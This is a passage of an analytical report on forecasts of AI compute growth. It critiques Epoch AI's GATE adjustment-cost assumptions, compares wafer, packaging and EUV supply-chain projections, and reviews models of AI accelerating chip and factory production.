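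Epoch AI presents its exponent for chips as a judgement. For ordinary capital, GATE uses an exponent of 2, which is standard in economics, and a timescale of 1 year, loosely based on estimates from British data for 1970 to 2000 and other studies. *GATE* argues that chips need a much higher exponent because their supply chain depends on advanced technologies and materials that are hard to scale up, including lithography machines. This makes an exponent above 2 plausible, but it isn't enough to choose between 3 and 5. For a doubling stock and a timescale of 2 years, that choice changes the cost by a factor of more than five.

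The depreciation rate of 30 percent a year at least comes from measurements. The Titan supercomputer contained 18,688 graphics chips, which lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. Some failed much earlier than expected, though, and the replacements that Titan's operators installed in 2017 lasted longer, so modern data centres may lose chips more slowly. The paper also cites obsolescence as a reason for the high rate. An obsolete chip is worth less, but it performs as many operations as before, so obsolescence alone shouldn't shrink a stock measured in operations.

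### An example that doesn't fit the formula

Both the paper and Epoch AI's online documentation explain the timescale using an example with an exponent of 2 and a timescale of 1 year. In this example, a planner who invests at a rate of 100 percent of the current stock per year loses about 70 percent of the investment to adjustment costs.

The formula gives a much smaller loss. With those settings, adding a share x of the stock costs (x + x²/2) times the stock's normal value. If the planner spends an amount equal to that value, then x + x²/2 = 1 and x = 0.73, so the planner gets chips worth 73 percent of the money and loses 27 percent. If the phrase instead means buying enough chips to match the existing stock, the cost is 1.5 times the stock's normal value and a third of the money is lost. Somebody probably confused the share lost with the share kept.

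The slip doesn't affect the simulations, but it could mislead anyone who chooses settings by hand. To lose 70 percent with an exponent of 2, the timescale would have to exceed 15 years. With GATE's actual defaults for chips, a planner who spends an amount equal to the stock's value loses 63 percent of that amount.

### A check against 2025

Epoch AI later estimated that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025, which allows a rough test of the defaults. Tripling in a year requires x to be about 1.4, so the chips should have cost 18.5 times their normal price. GATE's normal price is that of an H100, which the paper's appendix puts at about $40,000. Ignoring any improvement in the chips, the defaults therefore imply that buyers in 2025 paid about $740,000 for each H100's worth of computing power, far more than they actually paid.

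One reason is that the normal price already includes adjustment costs. Buyers paid about $40,000 for an H100 when the industry was already expanding very fast, so the price included whatever premium that speed required. GATE then adds the full penalty on top of that price.

The other reason is that in 2025 AI chips could still take wafers from phones and PCs. That source of growth is running out. Expansion that was cheap in 2025 could become very expensive once all additional wafers require additional machines, and a steep cost curve like GATE's might then be about right. GATE can't represent this change, because its cost depends only on how fast AI compute is growing, not on whether the wafers are new rather than taken from other products.

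A low starting stock partly hides the problem. The closest parameter GATE has to an initial stock is the computing power available to run AI at the start of 2025, which defaults to 10²⁸ operations a year. Epoch AI reached that figure by cutting estimates of the world's total about tenfold, since not all of that hardware could be used for AI training. This stock is equivalent to about 320,000 H100s and is worth only $10 billion at the normal price. GATE's default for initial spending on compute is $200 billion a year. At nearly 16 times the normal price, that buys 1.3 times the starting stock, and the stock grows about 2.7-fold in a year. So the model can begin with a realistic budget and growth rate only if chips are very expensive and the starting stock is very small.

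### No fabs, no tools and no waiting

Equation 7 sets no maximum speed for expanding the compute stock. The only absolute limit on the stock's size comes from the heat that computers give off, and at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year it is ten orders of magnitude above the starting point. Below that limit, the planner can always get more chips this year by giving up more consumption. In the real industry, higher spending can't always increase supply. Once ASML has sold every machine it can build in a year, a higher bid only changes who gets them.

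GATE runs in one-year steps, and money spent on chips adds to the stock without any construction delay. The two-year construction time in the data therefore makes chips more expensive but does not delay them. If new fabs took three years to produce anything, a planner who knew the future would order them well before AI became valuable. GATE's planner has a weaker reason to start early, which is to avoid the highest prices by spreading purchases over several years.

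As a third simplification, the model has a single stock of compute and no stocks of fabs or tools. It therefore omits the lag between extra tool deliveries and extra chips, and it makes the cost of new chips depend on how many chips already exist.

Suppose the stock is 100 units and the planner adds 100 more in the first year, at ten times the normal price. Ignoring wear, the planner can add 200 units the next year and 400 the year after at the same multiple, because each chip installed in a data centre makes the next one easier to produce, as if it had enlarged a fab. If the planner instead adds only 100 units in the second year, the multiple falls to 3.75. But the fabs that made the first 100 units could make another 100 without any new tools, so there should be hardly any adjustment cost.

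Better chips also raise the cost multiple. The stock is measured in operations, so x rises whether the industry makes more chips or faster ones. If the world makes the same number of chips every year and their efficiency improves at GATE's default rate of 27.5 percent a year, the computing power added each year grows at 27.5 percent, and eventually the stock does too. Because 30 percent of the stock wears out each year, growth at that rate requires additions of 57.5 percent a year. At x = 0.575, the planner pays 4.4 times the normal price for chips, even though the industry isn't expanding. If the number of chips also grew at Davidson's 22 percent, the multiple would be 6.9.

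Some extra cost for better chips is reasonable, because a finer manufacturing process often needs new machines. But existing production lines can make chips with a better design, and GATE already has a separate budget for the research behind that design. A cost that depended on growth in the number of chips made each year would better reflect the limit that toolmakers impose.

Lastly, the timescale and exponent stay the same throughout a simulation. Even if AI is doing 90 percent of the world's work, including physical work, expanding chip production at a given speed carries the same penalty as in 2025. Automation helps only indirectly, by making the world richer so that the planner can pay more. Users can choose a gentler cost curve before a run, which the paper suggests as a way to represent a breakthrough in fabrication technology.

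These simplifications bias the results in both directions. Leaving out waiting times and a maximum speed can make compute grow too fast, especially in the first few years. Charging for better chips and ignoring AI's help with construction make it grow too slowly, mostly later on. *GATE*'s conclusion lists chip manufacturing capacity among the constraints that its rising costs may not fully capture. Adding these constraints explicitly could substantially affect when and how widely AI is deployed, according to the paper.

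### Twenty-five trillion dollars in the first year

The planner invests heavily despite the steep costs. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the best choice in the default simulation is to invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24 percent of world output. They compare this with the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model three months earlier, gives a somewhat lower figure of about 20 percent of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year.

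The planner spends so much because reaching full automation even slightly sooner can justify an enormous payment. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do every task would capture much of that value.

Economic growth takes off almost immediately, with world output growing 23 percent in 2027, a prediction that Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely to come true. Growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. It passes 30 percent a year, their threshold for explosive growth, only once AI has automated 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

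Epoch AI built three optional additions to make the results less extreme. The first reduces the payoff from research, because companies don't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. The second makes investors unsure how much AI will ever be able to automate. The third stops workers who lose their tasks to AI from moving to other tasks. With all three, the economy grows 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

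The first addition on its own barely changes spending in 2025. If investors also see a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, initial spending falls from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent. Such doubts are one reason real companies order chips and fabs more cautiously than the planner does. None of the three additions makes chips harder to produce, so the published comparisons don't test how the model treats chip supply.

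The $25 trillion also buys far fewer chips than it would at normal prices. If all of it went on chips, the planner would add 5.4 times the default starting stock in the first year. Those chips would normally cost about $54 billion, so the planner would be paying around 460 times the normal price. If half the money went on research instead, the planner would still add 4.5 times the starting stock. Nearly all the chip spending goes to adjustment costs, so the $25 trillion reflects what the planner is willing to pay more than how many fabs or tools the world would build.

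In GATE, that money is a real loss because it uses up output that people could otherwise consume or invest. In an actual shortage, much of a high chip price would be profit for the companies that sell chips, memory and tools, and they could spend it on expanding. *GATE* blurs this distinction by describing adjustment costs partly as premiums that buyers may have to pay. A premium paid to a supplier would only move money within the world economy, so it would give the planner no reason to buy fewer chips.

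### What the reviewers said

The economist Ben Golub, in a review available from Epoch AI, called the model an impressive achievement and recommended publication. He particularly liked its treatment of hardware and software, in which better software improves every existing chip but better hardware improves only new ones. But he described its assumptions about adjustment costs as "controversial" and asked for an explanation of the formulas, especially the one for ordinary capital. That formula is equation 7 with an exponent of 2, so an explanation is needed even more for chips, where the exponent is higher and there is less evidence. Golub also thought that modelling has to start somewhere, and that an explicit formula gives people something to argue about.

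Greenblatt couldn't tell how GATE handled several questions he considers the most important in a takeoff, including whether AI could greatly change how fast people build fabs. AI might do so by automating the work or, once far beyond human ability, by bypassing the existing chip industry with something like nanotechnology. As far as he could tell, the model's assumptions on these questions amounted to ignoring superhuman performance, which he thought was a fatal flaw. GATE's equations support his objection on fab construction, since the timescale and exponent never change.

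He also tried the online version with Epoch AI's 95th-percentile settings and found the result much less aggressive than his own median forecast. He spent about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper, so the review is more useful as a list of mechanisms the model leaves out than as a thorough check of the model.

Two other economists, Benzell and Fradkin (2025), thought GATE was much too fast. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, they put the chance of 20 percent growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Benzell, who had commented on the model during its development, argued that even if AI capable of all non-physical work appeared the next day, two years would be too short to build the equipment to automate physical work. That would mean replacing much of the world's capital with different kinds, including huge numbers of robots. GATE doesn't include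 delays in building capital, whether for chips or for anything else.

Fradkin and Benzell also experimented with the online version of GATE. Fradkin shortened the range of effective compute over which automation happens, from 55 percent of the remaining distance to 40 percent, and the surge in growth came in 2028 instead of 2027. Benzell set the compute needed for full automation to the highest value allowed, 10⁴¹ operations, and still got 10 percent growth in 2030. He complained that the model had no setting for a world without takeoff.

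### How much the adjustment settings matter

Neither Benzell and Fradkin nor Epoch AI, in its published results, varies the timescale or the exponent. Greenblatt ran a 95th-percentile scenario, but it changes many settings at once, so it can't isolate the effect of either one. In Epoch AI's experience, the settings that have mattered most are the compute needed for full automation, the range over which automation happens, and the returns to hardware and software research, not adjustment costs. Epoch AI promised in the documentation to publish a sensitivity analysis that would give a clearer ranking.

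The returns to hardware research are also uncertain. The documentation lists them as 5.2, Davidson's estimate, but the two values the paper gives for the same equation (0.14 and 0.0769) imply returns of only 1.8. With lower returns, chips improve more slowly, and the planner has to rely more on producing more of them.

A hand calculation suggests why the adjustment settings may matter less than the huge range of cost multiples implies. It again assumes that the planner spends $25 trillion on chips in the first year, with the default starting stock.

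| Setting | Computing power added in the first year, as a multiple of the starting stock |
|---|---|
| Defaults (timescale 2 years, exponent 4) | 5.4 |
| Timescale of 1 year | 9.0 |
| Timescale of 4 years | 3.3 |
| Exponent of 3 | 11.8 |
| Exponent of 5 | 3.3 |

Varying one setting at a time across its whole range changes the first year's additions by less than a factor of four, or about half an order of magnitude, while effective compute has to grow by almost 11 orders of magnitude before AI can do everything. With a budget this large, a planner facing steeper costs gets somewhat fewer chips and wastes more money.

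The differences could still add up over several years, and a planner facing higher costs might also spend less or put more into software. Only a full simulation can include those responses. The online model can run one, but Epoch AI warns that the solver can fail to find the planner's best choice, especially for some ranges of settings. A surprising result is therefore worth rechecking with slightly different settings. Epoch AI also says that the outputs aren't its own forecasts, that they depend on the chosen assumptions, and that the model is more useful for showing general patterns than for producing numbers.

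## Supply-chain forecasts: counting wafers, packaging and lithography machines

GATE's planner can always get more chips by paying more. Other forecasters instead estimate how many wafers, memory stacks and packages the industry can produce each year, convert the total into a path for AI computing power, and use that path as a fixed input to a takeoff scenario. Before 2026 they mostly left out chipmaking tools, because AI used so few of the world's advanced wafers that packaging and memory seemed sure to run short long before lithography machines.

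### Epoch AI's 2024 study

In 2024 the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) examines whether that growth could last until the end of the decade. If the trend held, the largest run would then use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which would require almost 20 million H100s or their equivalent. Since a single lab could probably get at most a fifth of the world's supply, chipmakers would have to produce about 100 million of these chips.

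Packaging and high-bandwidth memory were the scarce inputs at the time. TSMC expected the capacity of its main packaging process to grow from about 14,500 wafers a month in December 2023 to 34,000 in December 2024, and planned to expand it by 60 percent a year through 2026. SK Hynix, the leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, expected demand for it to grow at about the same rate. Epoch AI used figures like these to project that output of AI chips would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year.

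Epoch AI based its wafer forecast on TSMC's capital spending, which grew 15 percent a year between 2014 and 2023 while the company's wafer capacity grew 8 percent a year. At the same ratio, raising spending by 50 percent a year, to match the growth TSMC forecast for AI servers, would expand capacity by 27 percent a year. Epoch AI chose a more cautious 5 to 20 percent a year for leading-edge wafers and assumed that AI chips would use about a fifth of them. Tool supply enters the study only through the ratio of spending growth to capacity growth. Capital spending pays for fabs and the machines inside them, so the calculation assumes that toolmakers can fill TSMC's orders, however fast those grow.

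The median projection allowed a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations, more than four times what the trend required, though the range ran from half to 25 times the requirement. Epoch AI expected electricity to run short before chips. Its *AI in 2030* (2025) still described growth to 2030 as feasible, but listed shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might not happen.

Supply then grew faster than the study projected, but wafers still ran short. Epoch AI later estimated that TSMC's packaging capacity rose about 2.6-fold in 2024 and almost doubled again in 2025. World output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers, which Epoch AI infers from TSMC's revenue, rose 53 percent, from 2.5 million in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025. Some of that increase probably came from 3 nm lines that were still ramping up in early 2024, but output rose 30 percent even between the last quarters of 2024 and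 2025.

Yet in March 2026 Chiam and colleagues named 3 nm wafers as one of the biggest constraints on AI, while the packaging shortage was easing. TSMC had little reason to add packaging lines for chips it could not make. It had also been slow to invest. Its capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began.

### The compute path behind AI 2027

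*AI 2027* is a scenario, published by AI Futures Project in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The scenario needed a path for computing power, and Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, supplied one. The world's stock grows tenfold, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year:

growth in compute (2.25) ≈ growth in computing power per unit of chip area (1.35) × growth in chip area produced (1.65)

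The factor of 1.35 extends a historical trend. Dean based the factor of 1.65 on packaging and memory production lines, expecting both kinds to double each year and then dividing by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package and need taller stacks of memory.

The forecast leaves out chipmaking tools and covers wafers only briefly. AI chips used at most 3 percent of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm capacity in 2023, and Dean estimated that they would need no more than about 40 percent of it by 2027, even if their production doubled every year. After that, Dean expected wafers to slow the growth of chip production from 1.65-fold to around 1.25-fold a year. Dean gives no calculation for the 1.25-fold figure, which happens to match Davidson's 22 percent, compounded continuously.

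Dean's forecast put the wafer shortage too late, partly because it treated 3 nm and 5 nm capacity as a single pool. In 2026 Nvidia and Amazon joined Google in moving their newest AI chips to 3 nm, the smaller part of that pool, and a chip designed for one process cannot simply switch to another. Dean's projected total of 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 has held up better, as Epoch AI counted more than 15 million.

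The scenario depends mainly on the leading AI company's computing power. Dean expected it to grow 3.4-fold a year, because the world's stock of computing power would grow and the company's share of it would rise by half each year. Once that share levels off and chip production grows only 1.25-fold a year, the company's growth slows towards 1.7-fold a year (1.35 × 1.25).

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) assumes slower growth in computing power and research staff than the earlier *AI 2027* did. Together, these changes delay the full automation of coding by about a year. The modellers mention limits on chip production as one reason growth might slow. But growth in computing power is still an input to the model, so anyone who expects a shortage of chipmaking tools has to work out separately how much to lower it.

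A lower path for computing power matters more if better software also requires more computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the two as closely tied, with the growth rate of AI's time horizon proportional to the growth rate of computing power. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluator METR, is the length of task (in human working time) that an AI can complete half the time. If growth in computing power fell from 3.4-fold to 1.7-fold a year, the time horizon would take more than twice as long to double. In Davidson's simplest calculation, by contrast, slower chip growth does not affect software progress.

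### How long phones and computers can supply the wafers

AI chip production can outgrow wafer production for as long as other buyers have wafers to give up. With growth written as a yearly multiple, the time this allows is:

years left = ln(1 ÷ AI's present share) ÷ ln(growth in AI's wafers ÷ growth in all wafers)

AI's current share of advanced wafers depends on which wafers are counted. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used about 12 percent of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2025. Chiam and colleagues' figure of just under 60 percent for 2026 covers only 3 nm wafers. Since 3 nm made up about 41 percent of the combined output at the end of 2025, that is roughly a quarter of all 3 nm and 5 nm wafers. AI's full share in 2026 is higher because this figure leaves out the 5 nm wafers used for AI chips. Nvidia still ships more of its Blackwell chips, which TSMC makes on a 5 nm-class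 process, than of its newer 3 nm Rubin chips.

The table gives the number of years until AI uses every wafer. Dean's growth factors are 1.65 for AI's wafers and 1.15 for all wafers. The doubling of AI's wafers is close to the pace at which packaging expanded in 2025, and the factor of 1.3 is the recent growth in wafer output.

| Starting share | AI 1.65, all wafers 1.15 | AI 2, all wafers 1.15 | AI 1.65, all wafers 1.3 | AI 2, all wafers 1.3 |
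|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% of 3 nm and 5 nm, 2025 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| 25% of 3 nm and 5 nm, 2026 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| 86% of 3 nm, 2027 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The 2026 row is probably the best guide for advanced wafers as a whole, and in it the process ends between 2028 and 2032. For 3 nm wafers, which the newest AI chips need, the process ends within months of 2027.

In practice, AI companies can gain fewer wafers than this, because phone and computer makers will keep some however much AI companies offer. TSMC also doesn't simply sell to the highest bidder. According to Dylan Patel, it would rather give Amazon capacity for ordinary processors than for AI chips, because it sees processors as the steadier business. On the other hand, Apple is moving its phone chips to the newer 2 nm process, which frees 3 nm wafers without AI companies having to outbid it.

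A 25 percent fall in sales of consumer devices would free enough memory wafers to meet only 20 to 27 percent of 2026 demand for high-bandwidth memory. Chiam and colleagues calculate that the freed ordinary memory would equal nearly 80 percent of that demand in bits, but high-bandwidth memory needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit. Memory makers also have less reason to switch to high-bandwidth memory than they once did, because the shortage has made ordinary memory about as profitable.

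Once AI's share of wafers reaches its maximum, AI chip output can grow no faster than wafer output. If wafer output grows by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 a year and performance per unit of area grows by a factor of 1.35, the computing power added each year grows by a factor of about 1.55 to 1.75. That would be a sharp slowdown, since the total stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

### The fab capex overhang

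Forecasters disagree about whether money could then speed up wafer production. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dean argue that it could. They point to a "fab capex overhang", meaning that chipmakers and toolmakers have spent very little compared with what AI companies already pay for chips.

TSMC had invested about $150 billion in fabs and equipment over five years. Spread over five years of use, that is $30 billion a year. Nvidia used about a fifth of the capacity, so about $6 billion of this investment supported about $200 billion of Nvidia revenue in 2025. That one year of revenue almost matched what the five largest chip equipment makers had spent on research and capital investment in 25 years, so Nvidia could pay for whole new generations of fabs.

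Suppliers may still hesitate, since a factory takes decades to pay for itself and the AI boom might not last that long. In the early 2000s, gas turbine makers expanded for a surge in electricity demand that didn't come, and they nearly went bankrupt. Dwarkesh Patel and Dean think high prices can overcome this fear. The largest turbine makers expect to earn about $100 billion over five years from 100 gigawatts of turbines, while investing around $5 billion a year. If data-centre companies paid double, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment but add only about 7 percent to the cost of the data centres. Patel and Dean suspect that the same is true of most other components.

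These comparisons are good evidence that AI companies could afford a much larger chip industry, but weaker evidence about how quickly it could grow, because past spending doesn't show how long it takes to train optics workers or equip a new factory. The money also has to reach the firms that would need to expand. So far, Nvidia and the memory makers have collected much of the profit from the shortage, while Dylan Patel says ASML has never raised its prices by more than its machines have improved.

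### Three and a half EUV machines per gigawatt

Dylan Patel expects EUV machines to become the main limit on AI computing power by 2028 or 2029. He starts from the chips in one gigawatt of data-centre capacity filled with Nvidia's Rubin systems:

- It takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, each with 20 EUV exposures, or 1.1 million exposures.
- Another 6,000 wafers at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of memory bring the total to roughly 2 million.
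- One machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, which makes about 590,000 exposures a year.
- Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to three and a half.

Three and a half lithography machines can expose the wafers for one gigawatt of AI chips in a year. The machines cost about $1.2 billion, and the gigawatt costs about $50 billion. If ASML doubled its prices, the gigawatt would cost at most 2.4 percent more, and the actual increase would be much smaller because the machines last for years. These figures support Dwarkesh Patel and Dean's point that buyers could easily pay more, and Dylan Patel's point that a very large industry depends on a very small one.

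Dylan Patel expects ASML's deliveries to rise from 70 machines in 2026 to 80 in 2027 and about 100 in 2030. The table adds these deliveries to 275 installed machines, the middle of his range, and fills in 90 for 2028 and 95 for 2029. The last column shows how many gigawatts of AI chips the installed machines could support in a year if they made nothing else.

| Year | Machines delivered | Installed at year's end | Growth in installed machines | Gigawatts a year, if all make AI chips |
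|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | 345 | 25% | 99 |
| 2027 | 80 | 425 | 23% | 121 |
| 2028 | 90 | 515 | 21% | 147 |
| 2029 | 95 | 610 | 18% | 174 |
| 2030 | 100 | 710 | 16% | 203 |

The number of installed machines grows at an average of 19 percent a year, compounded continuously, a little below Davidson's 22 percent for chip output. But this growth slows every year because deliveries rise by only about 9 percent a year.

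Patel's total for 2030 is 700 machines and 200 gigawatts a year. Machines that arrive during 2030 will contribute little that year, so 174 gigawatts is closer to what the industry could make. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a gigawatt a week, which would take only about 30 percent of that output, but supply would run short if several companies wanted as much.

The ratio of three and a half is itself uncertain. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that 2 million H100s would take about 5 percent of TSMC's 5 nm capacity, and that share can't have been more than 110,000 wafers. At 1.7 kilowatts each, those chips need 3.4 gigawatts, so a gigawatt of H100s took at most about 32,000 logic wafers, roughly half of Patel's figure for Rubin. Part of the gap probably arises because Rubin systems also need processors and networking chips made at 3 nm. Patel also leaves out improvements in the lithography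 machines, whose light sources are on course to double in power from 500 to 1,000 watts. A gigawatt powers more computing every year, too. Epoch AI found that chips' energy efficiency rose 1.28-fold a year between 2010 and 2024.

At least one scenario now uses Patel's count. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, starts from AI Futures Project's 2025 estimate that the world would have 435 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030. It lowers that estimate, mainly because of EUV limits. In its forecast, growth falls from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold in 2031, when the total reaches roughly 370 gigawatts. An earlier draft of the forecast gives AI Futures Project's newer figure for 2030 as 300 gigawatts. The 435-gigawatt estimate is also hard to reconcile with Dean's expected slowdown. Starting from Dean's 62 gigawatts at the end of 2027, production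 growing 1.25-fold a year would bring the total to only about 220 gigawatts by the end of 2030, unless chips of the same size drew much more power.

The EUV explanation doesn't quite fit the numbers. Growing from 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 in 2031 takes about 1,190 machine-years of EUV work. The machines in the table provide about 2,880 over the same six years, so AI would use 41 percent of their time. In 2031, when growth is slowest, it would use 36 percent. The remaining machine time might go to other products, or memory and packaging might run short first, as the forecasters suggest. But if AI companies could outbid nearly all other buyers, Patel's machine count would allow considerably faster growth than this forecast.

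Dwarkesh Patel suggested another way around the limit, which is to make AI chips on older 7 nm lines that don't need EUV machines. Dylan Patel thinks this could happen if computing power became valuable enough, but that the chips would be much worse than their raw speed suggests, partly because the links between them would be slow. On two popular AI models, Nvidia's Blackwell systems are about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, though their raw speed is only two or three times as high. Some of that gain comes from better networking, and designers could achieve part of the gain on older processes.

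Dylan Patel gave two reasons why ASML couldn't just double or triple its investment. ASML has more than 10,000 suppliers, and some depend on small groups of specialists, probably fewer than a thousand at Zeiss. The suppliers also haven't tried to expand quickly, because they don't believe the demand forecasts. He said AI labs know roughly how much they need, Nvidia plans for a bit less, and firms further up the chain plan for less still, sometimes half. Better forecasts or firm orders could fix the second problem, so his figure of 100 machines reflects what suppliers were planning in early 2026 more than a physical maximum. ASML has since announced that it will expand faster, by 30 percent in each of the next two years, according to Live in the Future's *ASML Just Announced 30% More EUV Capacity* (2026).

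### Longer waits at every step

Even a supplier that believes the forecasts needs time to build. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that these lead times would slow AI companies down, because bigger purchases take longer. A lab can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but a new data centre takes one to two years. Upgrading a fab takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months for ASML to deliver the machines, and building a new leading-edge fab takes four to five. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI adds about a year to the wait for each tenfold increase in a lab's computing power.

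The argument also depends on investors being more cautious than GATE's planner with its $25 trillion. Epoch AI expects real investors to expand in stages, checking the returns from each before paying for the next. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing power, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With the longer waits, Epoch AI estimates it would get there around 2035.

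Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold steps, but the delay can still reach five years if investors sit through the longer wait at every stage. If each stage is a 2.2-fold increase, each takes about four months longer than the one before, and five stages take about ten years instead of five. Epoch AI acknowledges that the wait might grow by only four months per tenfold increase, and the five stages would then take under seven years. Training runs could also keep growing quickly for another year or two if labs moved computing power from other uses.

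So far investors have been less cautious than this. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, Epoch AI reports. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, part of Epoch AI's *AI data centers* collection, Campbell Hutcheson found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Buyers also commit to chip orders well in advance. Dylan Patel says Nvidia has a large share of 3 nm wafers partly because it placed orders earlier than its rivals and couldn't cancel them. He says that when Google asked TSMC for more capacity late in 2025, it learned it could get perhaps 5 to 10 percent more for 2026.

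Early orders weaken the part of Epoch AI's argument that depends on investors waiting for results, but they don't make new fabs faster to build. Epoch AI estimates that a chipmaker that decides in 2026 to build a new leading-edge fab will get its first substantial output in 2030 or 2031. By about then, AI is likely to have used up the wafers it can take from other products.

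## Can AI speed up chip and tool production? Feedback-loop models and an industry reply

Epoch AI's timetable for a new fab assumes that people plan it, build it and make the machines inside it. If AI and robots did much of that work, each fab might take less time, and the industry might be able to build more of them at once. Forecasters disagree widely about how much this would help. Researchers at Forethought, where Davidson now works, think the number of automated factories could double in about a year, and later much faster. An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States expects AI to raise the growth rate of chip manufacturing by only 20 to 30 percent, for example from 14 percent a year to about 17 or 18 percent.

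### Loops through software, chip technology and chip production

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops. Each increases the supply of AI labour, which can then do more of the work that produced the increase. The loops differ mainly in how long one gain takes to lead to the next.

| What AI improves | Main delay before the gain feeds back | Role of chipmaking tools |
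|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new system, which takes months | None, as long as developers have enough chips |
| Chip technology | Months for a new design, longer if it needs new machines or a new fab | Better tools make better chips |
| Chip production | Years to build and equip a fab | More tools make more chips |

Forethought at first described the chip technology loop as taking months. A reader objected that improvements to ASML's machines probably take longer because they often require new fabs, and this was conceded in the reply.

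A research loop speeds up only if the returns to research are high enough. Suppose AI does all the research, and let r be the number of doublings in AI's efficiency that come from each doubling of cumulative research. Then:

time for the next doubling of research = 2^(1 − r) × time for the last one

If r is 1.3, each doubling takes 19 percent less time than the one before, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 23 percent longer, so progress gradually slows. Returns from better chips add to those from software, so a software loop with an r of 0.7, which would slow on its own, accelerates if chip research contributes another 0.5.

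Davidson estimated r for chips at 5.2, and the parameters in the GATE paper imply 1.8. Either figure is high enough for chip research to sustain an acceleration without help from software. But these figures measure the returns to research spending, which pays for trial wafers and test equipment as well as thinking. The formula also leaves out the wait for new chips.

Chip production doesn't have to meet this condition to keep growing. If a set of automated factories can copy itself, twice as many factories make twice as many copies, and growth continues at a constant rate even without new ideas. Any improvement in technology then makes growth accelerate. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, also think the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. But the factories have to be able to make everything they need, including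 the lithography machines, the mirrors inside those machines, and the equipment that polishes the mirrors.

This loop could also run through the whole economy. AI labour could enlarge the economy, which would then build more of everything, including fabs, much as in Davidson's 2023 model. The reader who raised the point about ASML expected most of the acceleration to come from automating chip production specifically, though energy production would also have to grow.

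### From better-run factories to robots that build factories

In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate how fast physical production could grow. Their account starts when AI can do most thinking but robots can't yet do most physical work. At that stage, AI directs human workers. It monitors them through cameras and microphones, advises each of them as they work, and uses what it observes to plan the factory.

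| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | about 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | about 2 times | Office workers whose jobs AI has taken move to physical work |

The three gains multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10. It happens once, because people can work only so efficiently.

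Fabs probably have less room for such a gain than most factories do. The estimate comes from bringing average firms up to the level of the best, and TSMC is already the best in its industry. Suppose 70 percent of a fab's chips work and its lithography machines run 90 percent of the time. If every chip worked and the machines never stopped, output would rise by 59 percent. Any further gain would have to come from processing more wafers per hour.

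Toolmakers may have more room to speed up production with AI. ASML's optics depend on a small group of specialists at Zeiss, and AI direction is supposed to turn ordinary workers into expert ones. Whether it would work for making mirrors depends on how much of the specialists' skill AI can learn and put into instructions.

For the stage when robots can do all the physical work, Davidson and Hadshar measure speed by how long robots and other machines take to double in number. They estimate this doubling time in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control the machines.

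The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (billions in the note, evidently by mistake). If all that value consisted of new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four, so Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

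The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and matches a highly productive person hour for hour might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. But robots that multiply quickly soon need new factories, which take one or two years to build, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the human thinking that goes into making robots. They trust this method less than the first.

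Most of the note gives the initial doubling time as about a year, but the end of the appendix gives it as "a few years". The difference matters because later doublings build on the first.

Growth speeds up as robots get cheaper to make. In most of the industries Davidson and Hadshar looked at, production had to double one to ten times before costs halved. For the whole economy, it had to double three times. They expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. The table shows what that implies if the first doubling takes a year.

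| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Length of the second doubling | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 9.5 months | 4.4 years |
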